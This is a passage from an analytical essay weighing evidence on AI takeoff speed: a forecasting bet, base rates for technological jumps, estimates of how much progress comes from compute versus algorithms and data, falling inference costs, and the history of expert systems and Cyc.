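Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding any event to which they gave different odds. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky gave 16 percent. Christiano said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors determine the pace of progress more than the smooth scaling of models does.

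In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubles the weight of Yudkowsky's forecasts relative to Christiano's. If no AI had succeeded, the relative weight of Christiano's forecasts would have risen by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.1. But the systems failed to solve the last and hardest problem, and Christiano had said that he would change his mind somewhat less if that happened.

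He had also noted that the bet was a limited test. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to break, and a surprise there would reveal little about progress in fields where many people work. Given those limits, a move of 20 percentage points looks generous.

Christiano's main forecast would fail if the world economy doubled in one year before it had doubled over a four-year period. He told Yudkowsky that he would also be wrong if human bottlenecks stopped AI from ever doubling the overall speed of AI research. Neither test is much use for planning. He admitted that a bet on world output was unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win it until right before the end.

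### Starting from the base rate

AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion. It first asked how often any technology jumps more than ten years ahead of its trend. As of 2018, it had verified about five cases and knew of several other likely ones, and it considered such jumps very rare among the measures of progress people care about. It then reviewed the arguments that AGI is different, and none persuaded it to raise the probability of such a jump much.

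The estimated chance of a leap depends heavily on the starting estimate. Suppose 2 percent of comparable technologies make a large jump, or odds of 1 to 49. An argument that is five times as likely to look sound if a leap is coming as if one isn't raises the odds to 5 to 49, or about 9 percent. Two independent arguments of that strength raise them to 25 to 49, or about 34 percent. Several moderately good arguments could therefore justify concern even if none is convincing alone. Christiano considered this possibility in *Takeoff Speeds* and rejected it, because he thought every argument on his list was just as compatible with continuous change.

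Yudkowsky objects to the procedure itself. He asks how people would react to an essay that assumed a fast takeoff by default and then showed that each argument for a slow one might fail. He has a point, because people have to choose which past cases are comparable. A leap looks very unlikely if the cases include ships and bridges, but a list of things that transformed the world would be much shorter and would include the human brain.

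A base rate for jumps is also a poor guide to technologies that are the first of their kind. AI Impacts replies that new inventions sometimes start high on some measure, but rarely on one that matters. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide with no smaller ones before it, but its width wasn't important to anyone. An invention that did something important should also cause a jump in a broader measure with an existing history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. By that standard, the Wright Flyer broke no important trend when it first flew, because it was not yet useful for transport.

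AI Impacts says it would expect more jumps if recent AI progress contained even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already worked hard to improve. It would also expect more if valuable technologies turned out to generally start at a high level, or if the range of human abilities turned out to be so narrow that AI would pass everyone at nearly the same time.

### Copying a finished AI

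One working AI could become a million within days, and this looks like a leap in the total amount of intelligence in the world.

AI Impacts answers that almost every product, especially software, costs far more to develop than to reproduce, and that such products seldom cause jumps. When a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player. Many people are in no hurry to switch, so adoption is gradual too.

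AI Impacts concludes that copying an AI can amplify a leap in capability but cannot create one. Suppose a million copies of an AI each do 95 units of work a day, and a new version does 100. Replacing every copy overnight raises the total by about 5 percent. If the old version did only 10 units, the same replacement would multiply the total by ten, but the new version would already have been a leap before anyone copied it.

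This seems right as long as the older system did the same job. If the older system could not do the job because it lacked one ability, AI Impacts would treat the arrival of that ability as the real discontinuity. Copying would still determine how quickly the ability affected the rest of the world.

### Fast capabilities and slow effects

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend gradualism even though they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They think the speed of human and organisational change, more than the models themselves, will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor took a related position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

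Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose discovery takes two years and trials take eight. If a new model cut discovery to an hour, that stage would go about 17,500 times faster, yet patients would get the drug after eight years instead of ten. A sudden leap in one capability would have only a modest effect. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how regulators and researchers could shorten trials safely.

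Kapoor and colleagues' position is therefore mostly about AI's effects, and someone could accept all of it and still expect capability to leap. Yudkowsky agrees with them about the bottlenecks. He remarked in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time on bureaucracy. But he expects a sufficiently capable AI to get around the bureaucracy. Kapoor and colleagues call this belief technological determinism, and they are surprised that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share it with the heads of AI companies.

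They also doubt that AI is close to automating its own research, because they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, and acceptable papers would count against this part of their view. The claim about effects would be weakened if a large, regulated field such as medicine reorganised itself about as fast as the models improve.

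## How much progress has come from computing power and how much from new methods

Hanson credited most AI successes to cheaper hardware running old methods, while Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter more. Chess allows a fairly clean comparison of hardware and algorithms, because anyone can run an old program on a new machine, or a new program on an old machine, and count the wins.

### Chess and Hex

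By a common rule of thumb, a chess program gains about 50 to 70 Elo points each time its speed doubles. A program with a 60-point lead would score about 59 percent against the slower version. The gain shrinks at high speeds, partly because very strong programs draw most of their games. By this rule, the 120 points that the average program gained when the Swedish association moved to faster computers correspond to about two doublings of speed.

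Running new programs on old machines shows what better methods add. In a 2020 test posted on LessWrong, Michael Hippke limited Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, to the number of positions it could have examined on older computers. He estimated that it would have beaten the human world champion while running on an ordinary 1994 desktop. Deep Blue, which beat the champion in 1997, was a supercomputer with hundreds of special chess chips. About twenty years of better software therefore made up for the difference between a supercomputer and a desktop.

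The comparison slightly overstates software's contribution, because some of the improvement in method depended on more computing power. Stockfish's developers check each proposed change by having volunteers' computers play thousands of test games, which nobody could have afforded in 1994.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied a simpler game, Hex, in more detail. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Researchers can make the game harder by enlarging the board. Jones trained many players with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns from games against itself and searches ahead before each move. On every board size, each further step in playing strength multiplied the training compute required. The results on small boards also predicted those on large boards well.

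Doubling training compute improves play more in some games than in others. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) compares Jones's Hex results with results for Connect Four and Pentago on the same scale. In Hex, a player's odds of winning rise roughly in proportion to its training compute raised to the power 1.3. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.5, so a player trained with twice its opponent's compute wins about 71 percent of the time. The exponent is much smaller in Connect Four and Pentago.

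Jones also found that training can replace search during play. A Hex program with ten times as much training needs only about a tenth as much search to play equally well. Suppose that, of two equally good programs, one takes 1,000 units of compute to train and 10 to run for each game, while the other takes 10,000 to train and 1 to run. After 1,000 games both have used 11,000 units, and from then on the program with more training has used less compute in total.

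Developers of language models can use more computing power to train a model or to run it after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes these as training-time and test-time scaling. In test-time scaling, a finished model makes several attempts, thinks for longer or checks its answers. Most estimates of where AI progress comes from count only training compute, so gains from longer thinking can look like gains from better methods.

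### Scaling laws

Researchers usually measure a language model by how badly it predicts the next piece of text, since it has no built-in Elo rating. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to compute, model size or the amount of data. Usually the error falls in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power. If the power is −0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, because 10 to the power −0.05 is about 0.89. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

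| Compute | Error left if the power is −0.05 | Error left if the power is −0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 81% |
| 100 times | 79% | 65% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 53% |
| 1 million times | 50% | 28% |

The exponent of −0.093 comes from a recent experiment on small language models. It applies only to the part of the error that a better model could remove. Some error always remains because no model can be certain how a sentence will continue.

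Developers use these laws to plan. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a much larger model will perform. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that scaling laws are regularities within one family of experiments, not laws of physics. A curve fitted to one network design and one collection of text may not hold for another.

A small improvement in predicting text, such as the 11 percent cut in error from ten times the compute, can go with a large improvement in what a model can do. A smooth scaling law is therefore little help in predicting whether useful abilities will also arrive smoothly.

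### Vinge's logarithm

Vinge described a similar pattern in 1998, in his reply to the commentators on his singularity essay. He imagined somebody in 2050 explaining why superhuman AI had never arrived, and invented a law to serve as the explanation, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware speed, bandwidth and memory, so each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount of effectiveness. Vinge said he wasn't claiming that this was true and that he had no measure of effectiveness.

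Chess ratings rise roughly with the logarithm of computing speed, so each doubling of speed adds a similar number of points. A logarithmic relationship still allows steady progress if hardware grows exponentially. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to some score, and compute grows tenfold every two years. The score then rises by 5 points a year for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate.

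Whether the law holds also depends on the metric. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a single capability score and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which fits Vinge's law. They also related the score to the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long each task takes a person. Together, the two formulas imply that models can complete tasks about four times as long with ten times the training compute, and about 17 times as long with a hundred times the compute, so the returns measured by task length are much better than logarithmic.

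### Dividing the credit

Researchers compare methods with hardware by expressing both in units of compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, it counts as a threefold algorithmic gain. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. If physical compute grows 4-fold and methods improve 3-fold in a year, effective compute grows 12-fold.

The two factors multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes logarithms the natural way to divide the credit. The logarithm of 4 is 56 percent of the logarithm of 12, so 56 percent of the credit goes to compute and 44 percent to methods.

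Early estimates were close to this. Grace's 2013 report looked at six domains: logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. In many of them, better algorithms contributed about 50% to 100% as much to progress as hardware did, so hardware accounted for about half to two-thirds of the total. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

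For language models, a 2024 Epoch AI study found much faster progress. It estimated that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, nearly threefold a year, while the compute behind the models grew about ten-million-fold. On those figures, compute accounts for 62 percent of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

Estimates like these depend on comparing models that companies happen to have released. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) shows how misleading such comparisons can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 244-million-fold in a year. More careful statistical models have to assume how compute, time and capability are related, and relaxing one such assumption suggests that the 2024 estimate of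 yearly growth could be as much as nine times too high.

One current best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Together, these rates would increase effective compute 41-fold a year, with compute contributing 38 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. That share would be 67 percent if methods improved twofold a year and 27 percent if they improved fiftyfold. These figures are too uncertain to settle which factor matters more.

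The 4.1-fold figure may also be out of date. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose in the year before it wrote without much growth in training compute. Spending on compute has not slowed, however. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but these figures include the cost of running models for customers.

### Which methods mattered

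Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the methods directly by taking a small modern transformer, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers, and replacing its components with older versions one at a time. For each component, they measured how much less compute the newer version needed to reach the same error.

| Newer component | Gain in efficiency |
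|---|---|
| Where and how the network rescales its internal signals | 1.87 times |
| The rule for adjusting the numbers during training | 1.67 times |
| How the network keeps track of word order | 1.44 times |
| The function each artificial neuron applies to its input | 1.17 times |
| The schedule for making smaller adjustments as training goes on | under 1.05 times |

These modest gains do not multiply when changes are combined. If they did, four changes that researchers made after the first transformer of 2017 would together have improved efficiency 3.55-fold, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it, so the swap exaggerates how much better the modern engine is.

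They also compared the transformer with its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text in order and carries a memory of what it has read. At the small scale of these tests, a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements not covered by these tests would bring the total gain to less than 100-fold. That left most of Epoch AI's 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

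Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million adjustable numbers for the transformer. Removable error fell as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19 percent of this error for a transformer and about 14 percent for an LSTM.

The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. If an LSTM uses compute *C*, the transformer reaches the same error with less, and the saving grows in proportion to

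*C* to the power (1 − 0.067/0.093), or about *C* to the power 0.28.

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's saving about 1.9 times larger, without any new ideas. If the two designs are equally efficient at some small scale, the transformer is about 7 times as efficient with a thousand times as much compute, and about 48 times as efficient with a million times as much.

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers divided compute between model size and training text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following their rule would make the model about 29 times larger and the text about 3.5 times longer. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues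 at DeepMind found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow equally, so each should be ten times larger. Later work traced the error partly to the small models that Kaplan's group had used. The error wasted little compute at that size, but it wasted much more as developers scaled up.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute that developers were using in 2023:

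| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Balancing model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The total works out to about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Epoch AI's total of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could come from better data, many small improvements they did not count, or errors in their own curves.

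Those errors could be large. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure is about 10²², so the result depends on extending a line about 100,000-fold beyond the data. If the difference between the two powers is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measurements at small scale. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930. LSTMs might also do better with the years of tuning that transformers have had. The finding that one or two changes dominate holds under these adjustments, but the exact multiple is not very reliable.

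### Speed or insight

How far the transformer was an insight rather than the equivalent of a speed-up depends on how much compute people had. It was a new design that soon displaced the LSTM, but evidence from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that an LSTM with enough extra compute could have matched it. The LSTM would have needed about 8 times as much compute at small scale, which faster hardware can easily supply in a few years, but hundreds of times as much at 2023 scale, which no developer could afford.

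This also means that logarithms can't divide the credit cleanly. Suppose an idea multiplies efficiency by 8 at the old scale and by 350 at the new one. The idea without more chips would have brought an 8-fold gain, and more chips without the idea would have brought no gain in efficiency. Most of the 350-fold gain needed both, so assigning it to either one is arbitrary. The 2024 estimates counted it as progress in methods, but Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of it should be attributed to the steady growth of compute.

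Even the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Many recent models are transformers with a "mixture of experts", a network divided into parts, only a few of which process each word. As developers scale up a series of such models, their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

A new method is more likely to cause a sudden leap if the hardware it needs already exists. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, and its advantage grew gradually over the following years as they built bigger machines. If they had found it in 2023, with larger machines already running LSTMs, most of the gain would have been available at once. This gives some experimental support to the idea of a hardware overhang. It also means that researchers can miss an important idea if they only test it at small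 scale, because a method that looks slightly worse on a small machine may look much better on a large one.

The same result weakens the case that methods will keep improving without more hardware. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain. Moore's law brought a gain of about 32-fold in the same time.

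### The Rosetta Stone estimate

Ho and colleagues reached a higher figure by starting from test scores rather than prediction error. Individual tests soon become too easy to be informative, and older and newer models have often taken different tests, so they gave each model an ability and each test a difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and its expected score rises towards 100 percent as its ability increases. If models A and B took an easy test, and B and C took a hard one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. The analysis covers 179 models, 38 tests and 1,324 scores. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses the same approach.

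To separate the effects of compute and methods, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of models from Meta. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points of ability. The best models were gaining about 0.55 points a year, of which about 0.3 would have come from better methods even with compute held fixed. Gaining 0.3 points through compute alone would take about six times as much compute, so a year of improvement in methods has about the same effect as a sixfold increase in compute.

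Compute growing 4.1-fold a year would add about 0.24 points, or about 44 percent of the full 0.55. The 0.3 points from methods account for nearly all the rest.

The sixfold figure depends heavily on which family is used to estimate the value of compute. Two families give four- or fivefold, and the third gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

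The estimates of sixfold a year and 2.1-fold a year are not directly comparable. Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated 2.1-fold, held the training text constant, stopped at 2023 and measured only how well models predict text. Ho and colleagues, who estimated sixfold, included whatever raised test scores, such as better data and some training after the main run. They also assumed that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and said that they lacked the data to check this. If newer methods make extra compute more useful, as the transformer did, then some of the sixfold gain comes from scaling up.

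They also tested whether their score could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations in which the rate had not changed. In the real data, the rate rose 1.95-fold around April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold they had set and several months before the first reasoning models.

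### Better text

Neither estimate separates improvements in model design from improvements in training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for most of the progress. Early language models learned from roughly collected web pages. Developers now filter text heavily, mix it in chosen proportions, and generate some of it with other models. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs can also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability while using 3 percent of the training compute. The overall saving is smaller because the larger model had to be trained first.

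Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models on different combinations of recipes and text. They used one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved the models as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe matched using 3.7 times the compute. The newest text came from a much larger part of the web, and a trained program had picked out the pages most likely to help.

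Multiplying the two gains gives about 44, but changing both at once gave only about 15, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han also used small models, for which careful selection of training text probably matters more. A large model can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm, and developers of the largest models need so much text that they cannot be very selective. Patel and Han think the main achievement of new model designs was to make huge training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment that measures how much compute a design saves at small scale would largely miss this.

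Better data is closer to accumulated knowledge than to faster computing or new insight. This resembles Lenat's claim that AI systems mostly lack knowledge, except that here people improved the knowledge by selecting text rather than writing entries. Estimates that divide progress into compute and algorithms have counted much of this accumulation as new ideas.

The balance may be shifting again. In 2025, Millidge saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more, including new ways to train models by trial and error, which produced the reasoning models. He thought data had helped even there, because a model can learn by trial and error only if it sometimes succeeds, and earlier training on text had finally made models good enough for that.

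Combining each estimate with compute growth of 4.1-fold a year gives a wide range of answers:

| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods and data | What it includes | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Public recipes and text, small models | 76% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Mostly model design, to 2023 | 66% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | Anything that raises test scores | 44% |
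| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | All training, including after the main run | 38% |

The more an estimate includes, the smaller compute's share becomes. The figure from Patel and Han may also be low because they measured it only on small models, where gains that grow with scale would hardly show. The figure from Gundlach and colleagues includes such gains, mostly by extrapolating from small experiments. Compute has probably supplied between a third and two-thirds of recent progress, and none of the estimates attributes nearly all of it to either compute or new methods.

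### The falling price of a given ability

Customers care more about the price of running a model than about the compute used to train it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop.

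According to Roodman and Bye, this is six times faster than the fall in the price of compute. If they are comparing compound rates, cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost by about a third each year. The rest must come from smaller models that do the same work, better ways of running them, and lower profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a somewhat slower fall, of 5- to 10-fold a year, and likewise attributes it to a combination of hardware, algorithms and economic forces.

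The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Profit margins probably explain some of the early drop. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its rivals catch up. Some companies may also sell below cost to win customers, in which case low prices make the technical improvement look larger than it is.

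Counting chips by their raw speed can understate hardware progress too. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

A 13-fold fall in price makes an existing ability available to more people, or lets the same budget pay for more copies and longer thinking, but it does not raise capability 13-fold. Among the three causes, it works like a speed improvement, even though much of it comes from better methods.

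### Who predicted deep learning better

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky explicitly predicted the deep-learning boom, and people who revisit their debate still disagree about who came closer.

Hanson's view of computing power has held up better than Yudkowsky's. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. The AI boom that began in 2012 depended on much more hardware than that. AlexNet's designers used graphics chips to train a far larger network than they otherwise could have, and the compute behind leading systems has grown enormously since.

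Yudkowsky's defenders reply with a thought experiment. They say researchers in 2008 could have made quick progress on their own machines with today's research papers, but would still have had to invent the transformer if they had received today's chips instead. The results from Gundlach and colleagues count against the first claim, because the better algorithms were worth comparatively little on small machines. The results support the second claim, because an LSTM would have wasted most of the new chips' power.

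On knowledge, Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would lead nowhere, and Hanson was wrong to find it promising. But Hanson also said that AI would need a vast amount of human content in some form, and language models do need it. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for narrow tools that didn't need much content. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can produce all the practice it needs. Language models are more general, and the gains that Patel and Han found from better text support Hanson's view.

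Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether improvements would spread between AI projects. Yudkowsky thought the projects' designs would differ so much that an advance in one would be of little use to the others. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in most other technologies. Nearly all leading language models are now transformers, and a useful change to one can often help the rest. A single team's leap is harder to sustain if rivals can copy each advance. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about whether AIs would share what they had learned, because developers usually train a new model from scratch instead of directly transferring what an old one learned.

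Yudkowsky has since said that, on Hanson's view, there should not be a system like GPT-3, a single fairly simple network that handles many subjects. The criticism is fair, because Hanson expected general systems to need many specialised parts. But Yudkowsky had not clearly predicted such a network either, and he had been dismissive of large neural networks with little design behind them.

Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as the product of hundreds of small improvements on GPT-3, which is how Hanson expected progress to work. Powerful general insights also seem to be as rare as Hanson said, since Gundlach and colleagues found only one new design of that kind in eleven years of work on language models. But that design accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain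 they could trace, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

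## What happened when specialised systems were combined

Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that enough accumulated knowledge would bring a qualitative change. Several projects lasted long enough to test this, either by continually adding rules to one program or by joining specialised programs together.

### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN, the Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, had about 500 rules. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues gave it ten meningitis cases and compared its prescriptions with those of five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford. Eight outside experts, who did not know which prescriptions came from a computer, rated 65 percent of MYCIN's as acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the individual specialists. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, but a few hundred rules were evidently enough to match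 specialists at this task.

John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 how little information MYCIN had outside its specialty. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing more. The drug would kill the bacteria, but MYCIN had no rules about death, and the patient would probably have died of diarrhoea long before the two weeks were over.

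Expert systems were also hard to combine, because their builders usually wrote the knowledge for one use. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) give the example of a payroll program containing tax rules, which programmers would have to recode before it could give tax advice. They also note that systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of where their knowledge stops applying, so a second program could not detect when the first one's answers were unreliable.

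The expert system XCON was a commercial success. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, so nearly every order was different, and DEC's attempts to check orders with conventional programs had failed. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the system that DEC used instead and later called XCON. It checked whether an order was complete, changed it if necessary, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

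In 1980 the program had 480 rules about configuration, plus some more general ones. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. The program still performed well, but it was getting harder to modify, and DEC had started rewriting it in a new language.

Upkeep on this scale limits how many rules a team can accumulate. If a team can write or revise 3,100 rules a year, and half of all existing rules need revision each year, the collection stops growing at 6,200 rules because revision then takes up all the team's time. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected existing knowledge to make new knowledge easier to add, but in XCON it made the work harder, partly because DEC kept changing its products. Facts about gravity or death are less affected by this kind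 of change.

Sales of expert systems as a whole also grew less than expected. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reproduces a 1985 forecast that yearly sales would rise from $74 million to $810 million by 1990. They never reached that level, and by 2000 most of the companies that had sold expert-system tools no longer existed. Some of the technology survived inside ordinary business software, and some systems remained very useful. At the drug company Eli Lilly, one system did 40 hours a month of work that a fermentation expert had previously done. But these successes were in separate fields, and together they did not produce a more general system.

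### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc was supposed to supply the common sense that would connect such systems, but it missed the crossover that Lenat had predicted for 1994. In 1995, Lenat estimated that the project had taken about 100 person-years and produced a million hand-written assertions, far fewer than the 50 million entries he had predicted in 1989. He still thought Cyc was approaching the point where it could learn by reading, and had high hopes for the next ten years.

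Part of the shortfall came from a change of format. The team had begun with tables of objects and their properties, but these could not easily express what somebody believes or wants, so it switched to formal logic. Lenat also considered the number of assertions a poor measure. For example, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and a single assertion that people in one occupation are usually not in another replaced about a million assertions such as "doctors are rarely plumbers".

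Lenat then moved the project into a company, Cycorp. In 2001 Cycorp released part of Cyc to the public. Lenat hoped volunteers would help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as he thought a typical person knows. Cycorp withdrew the public version in 2017. By then Lenat regarded the general part of the work as largely finished. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a new company, Lucid, was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, and was also building a personal assistant.

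*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reports that building Cyc took 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of hand-written assertions. Cycorp says the first decade cost $100 million. Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* puts the total cost at $200 million for 30 million rules, and finds no evidence that Cyc ever became generally intelligent.

These totals allow a rough test of the crossover. In 1989 Lenat reported that each new fact was taking less work to enter, because the team could describe it with concepts that Cyc already had. If that effect had kept growing, output per person should have risen steeply.

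| Period | Assertions added | Person-years | Assertions per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1995 | 1 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1995 to 2023 | about 29 million | 1,900 | about 15,000 |

Output per person rose by about half in the later period. Some of that increase probably came from commercial work, since a client's written rules are easier to formalise than common sense. The comparison is rough because assertions vary so much in scope, but a system learning mostly by itself would have shown a far larger increase.

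Project Halo, a test funded by the company Vulcan, compared Cyc with smaller systems. Three teams, including one from Cycorp, had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their systems then answered 100 new questions modelled on the advanced chemistry tests that American high-school students take for college credit, and three chemistry professors marked the answers. In the results, published in 2004, all three systems did about as well as an average student. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than the others, but its system scored slightly lower and took over 12 hours, while the other two took 2 and 5 hours.

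Cycorp lost some marks for a reason unrelated to knowledge. When its system could not prove an answer correct, it tried to rule out the others, and it sometimes gave several letters for one multiple-choice question. Most of the exam also depended more on chemistry than on common sense. But another team's system was clearly ahead on the part that included questions needing some everyday knowledge. Cyc's extra facts gave no measurable advantage in learning a new subject, though the breadth hypothesis predicted one.

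### Too little knowledge or the wrong format

Cyc's output figures contain no sign that it was nearing a threshold, though its defenders can argue that it never had enough knowledge for a fair test. If a typical person knows 100 million things, Cyc got less than a third of the way. But the target had started at under a million entries and kept rising, and a threshold can't be ruled out if it keeps moving.

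A better defence is that Cyc stored its knowledge in the wrong format. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but asks how to encode and use it. Lenat and Marcus admit that this was a serious problem. Cyc needed a logic expressive enough for anything people say to one another, and general reasoning in such a logic is extremely slow. Cyc's general theorem prover, the program for drawing any conclusion that follows from its assertions, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team quietly switched it off around 2013, with no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

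Cyc relied on specialised reasoners. One handles chains of locations and can immediately determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another solves quadratic equations, and a third balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its staff asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

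This made Cyc one of the largest combinations of specialised components ever built. It also counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that researchers already understood reasoning well enough and lacked only knowledge, because the team had the facts but often needed a new method before Cyc could use them quickly.

### Watson

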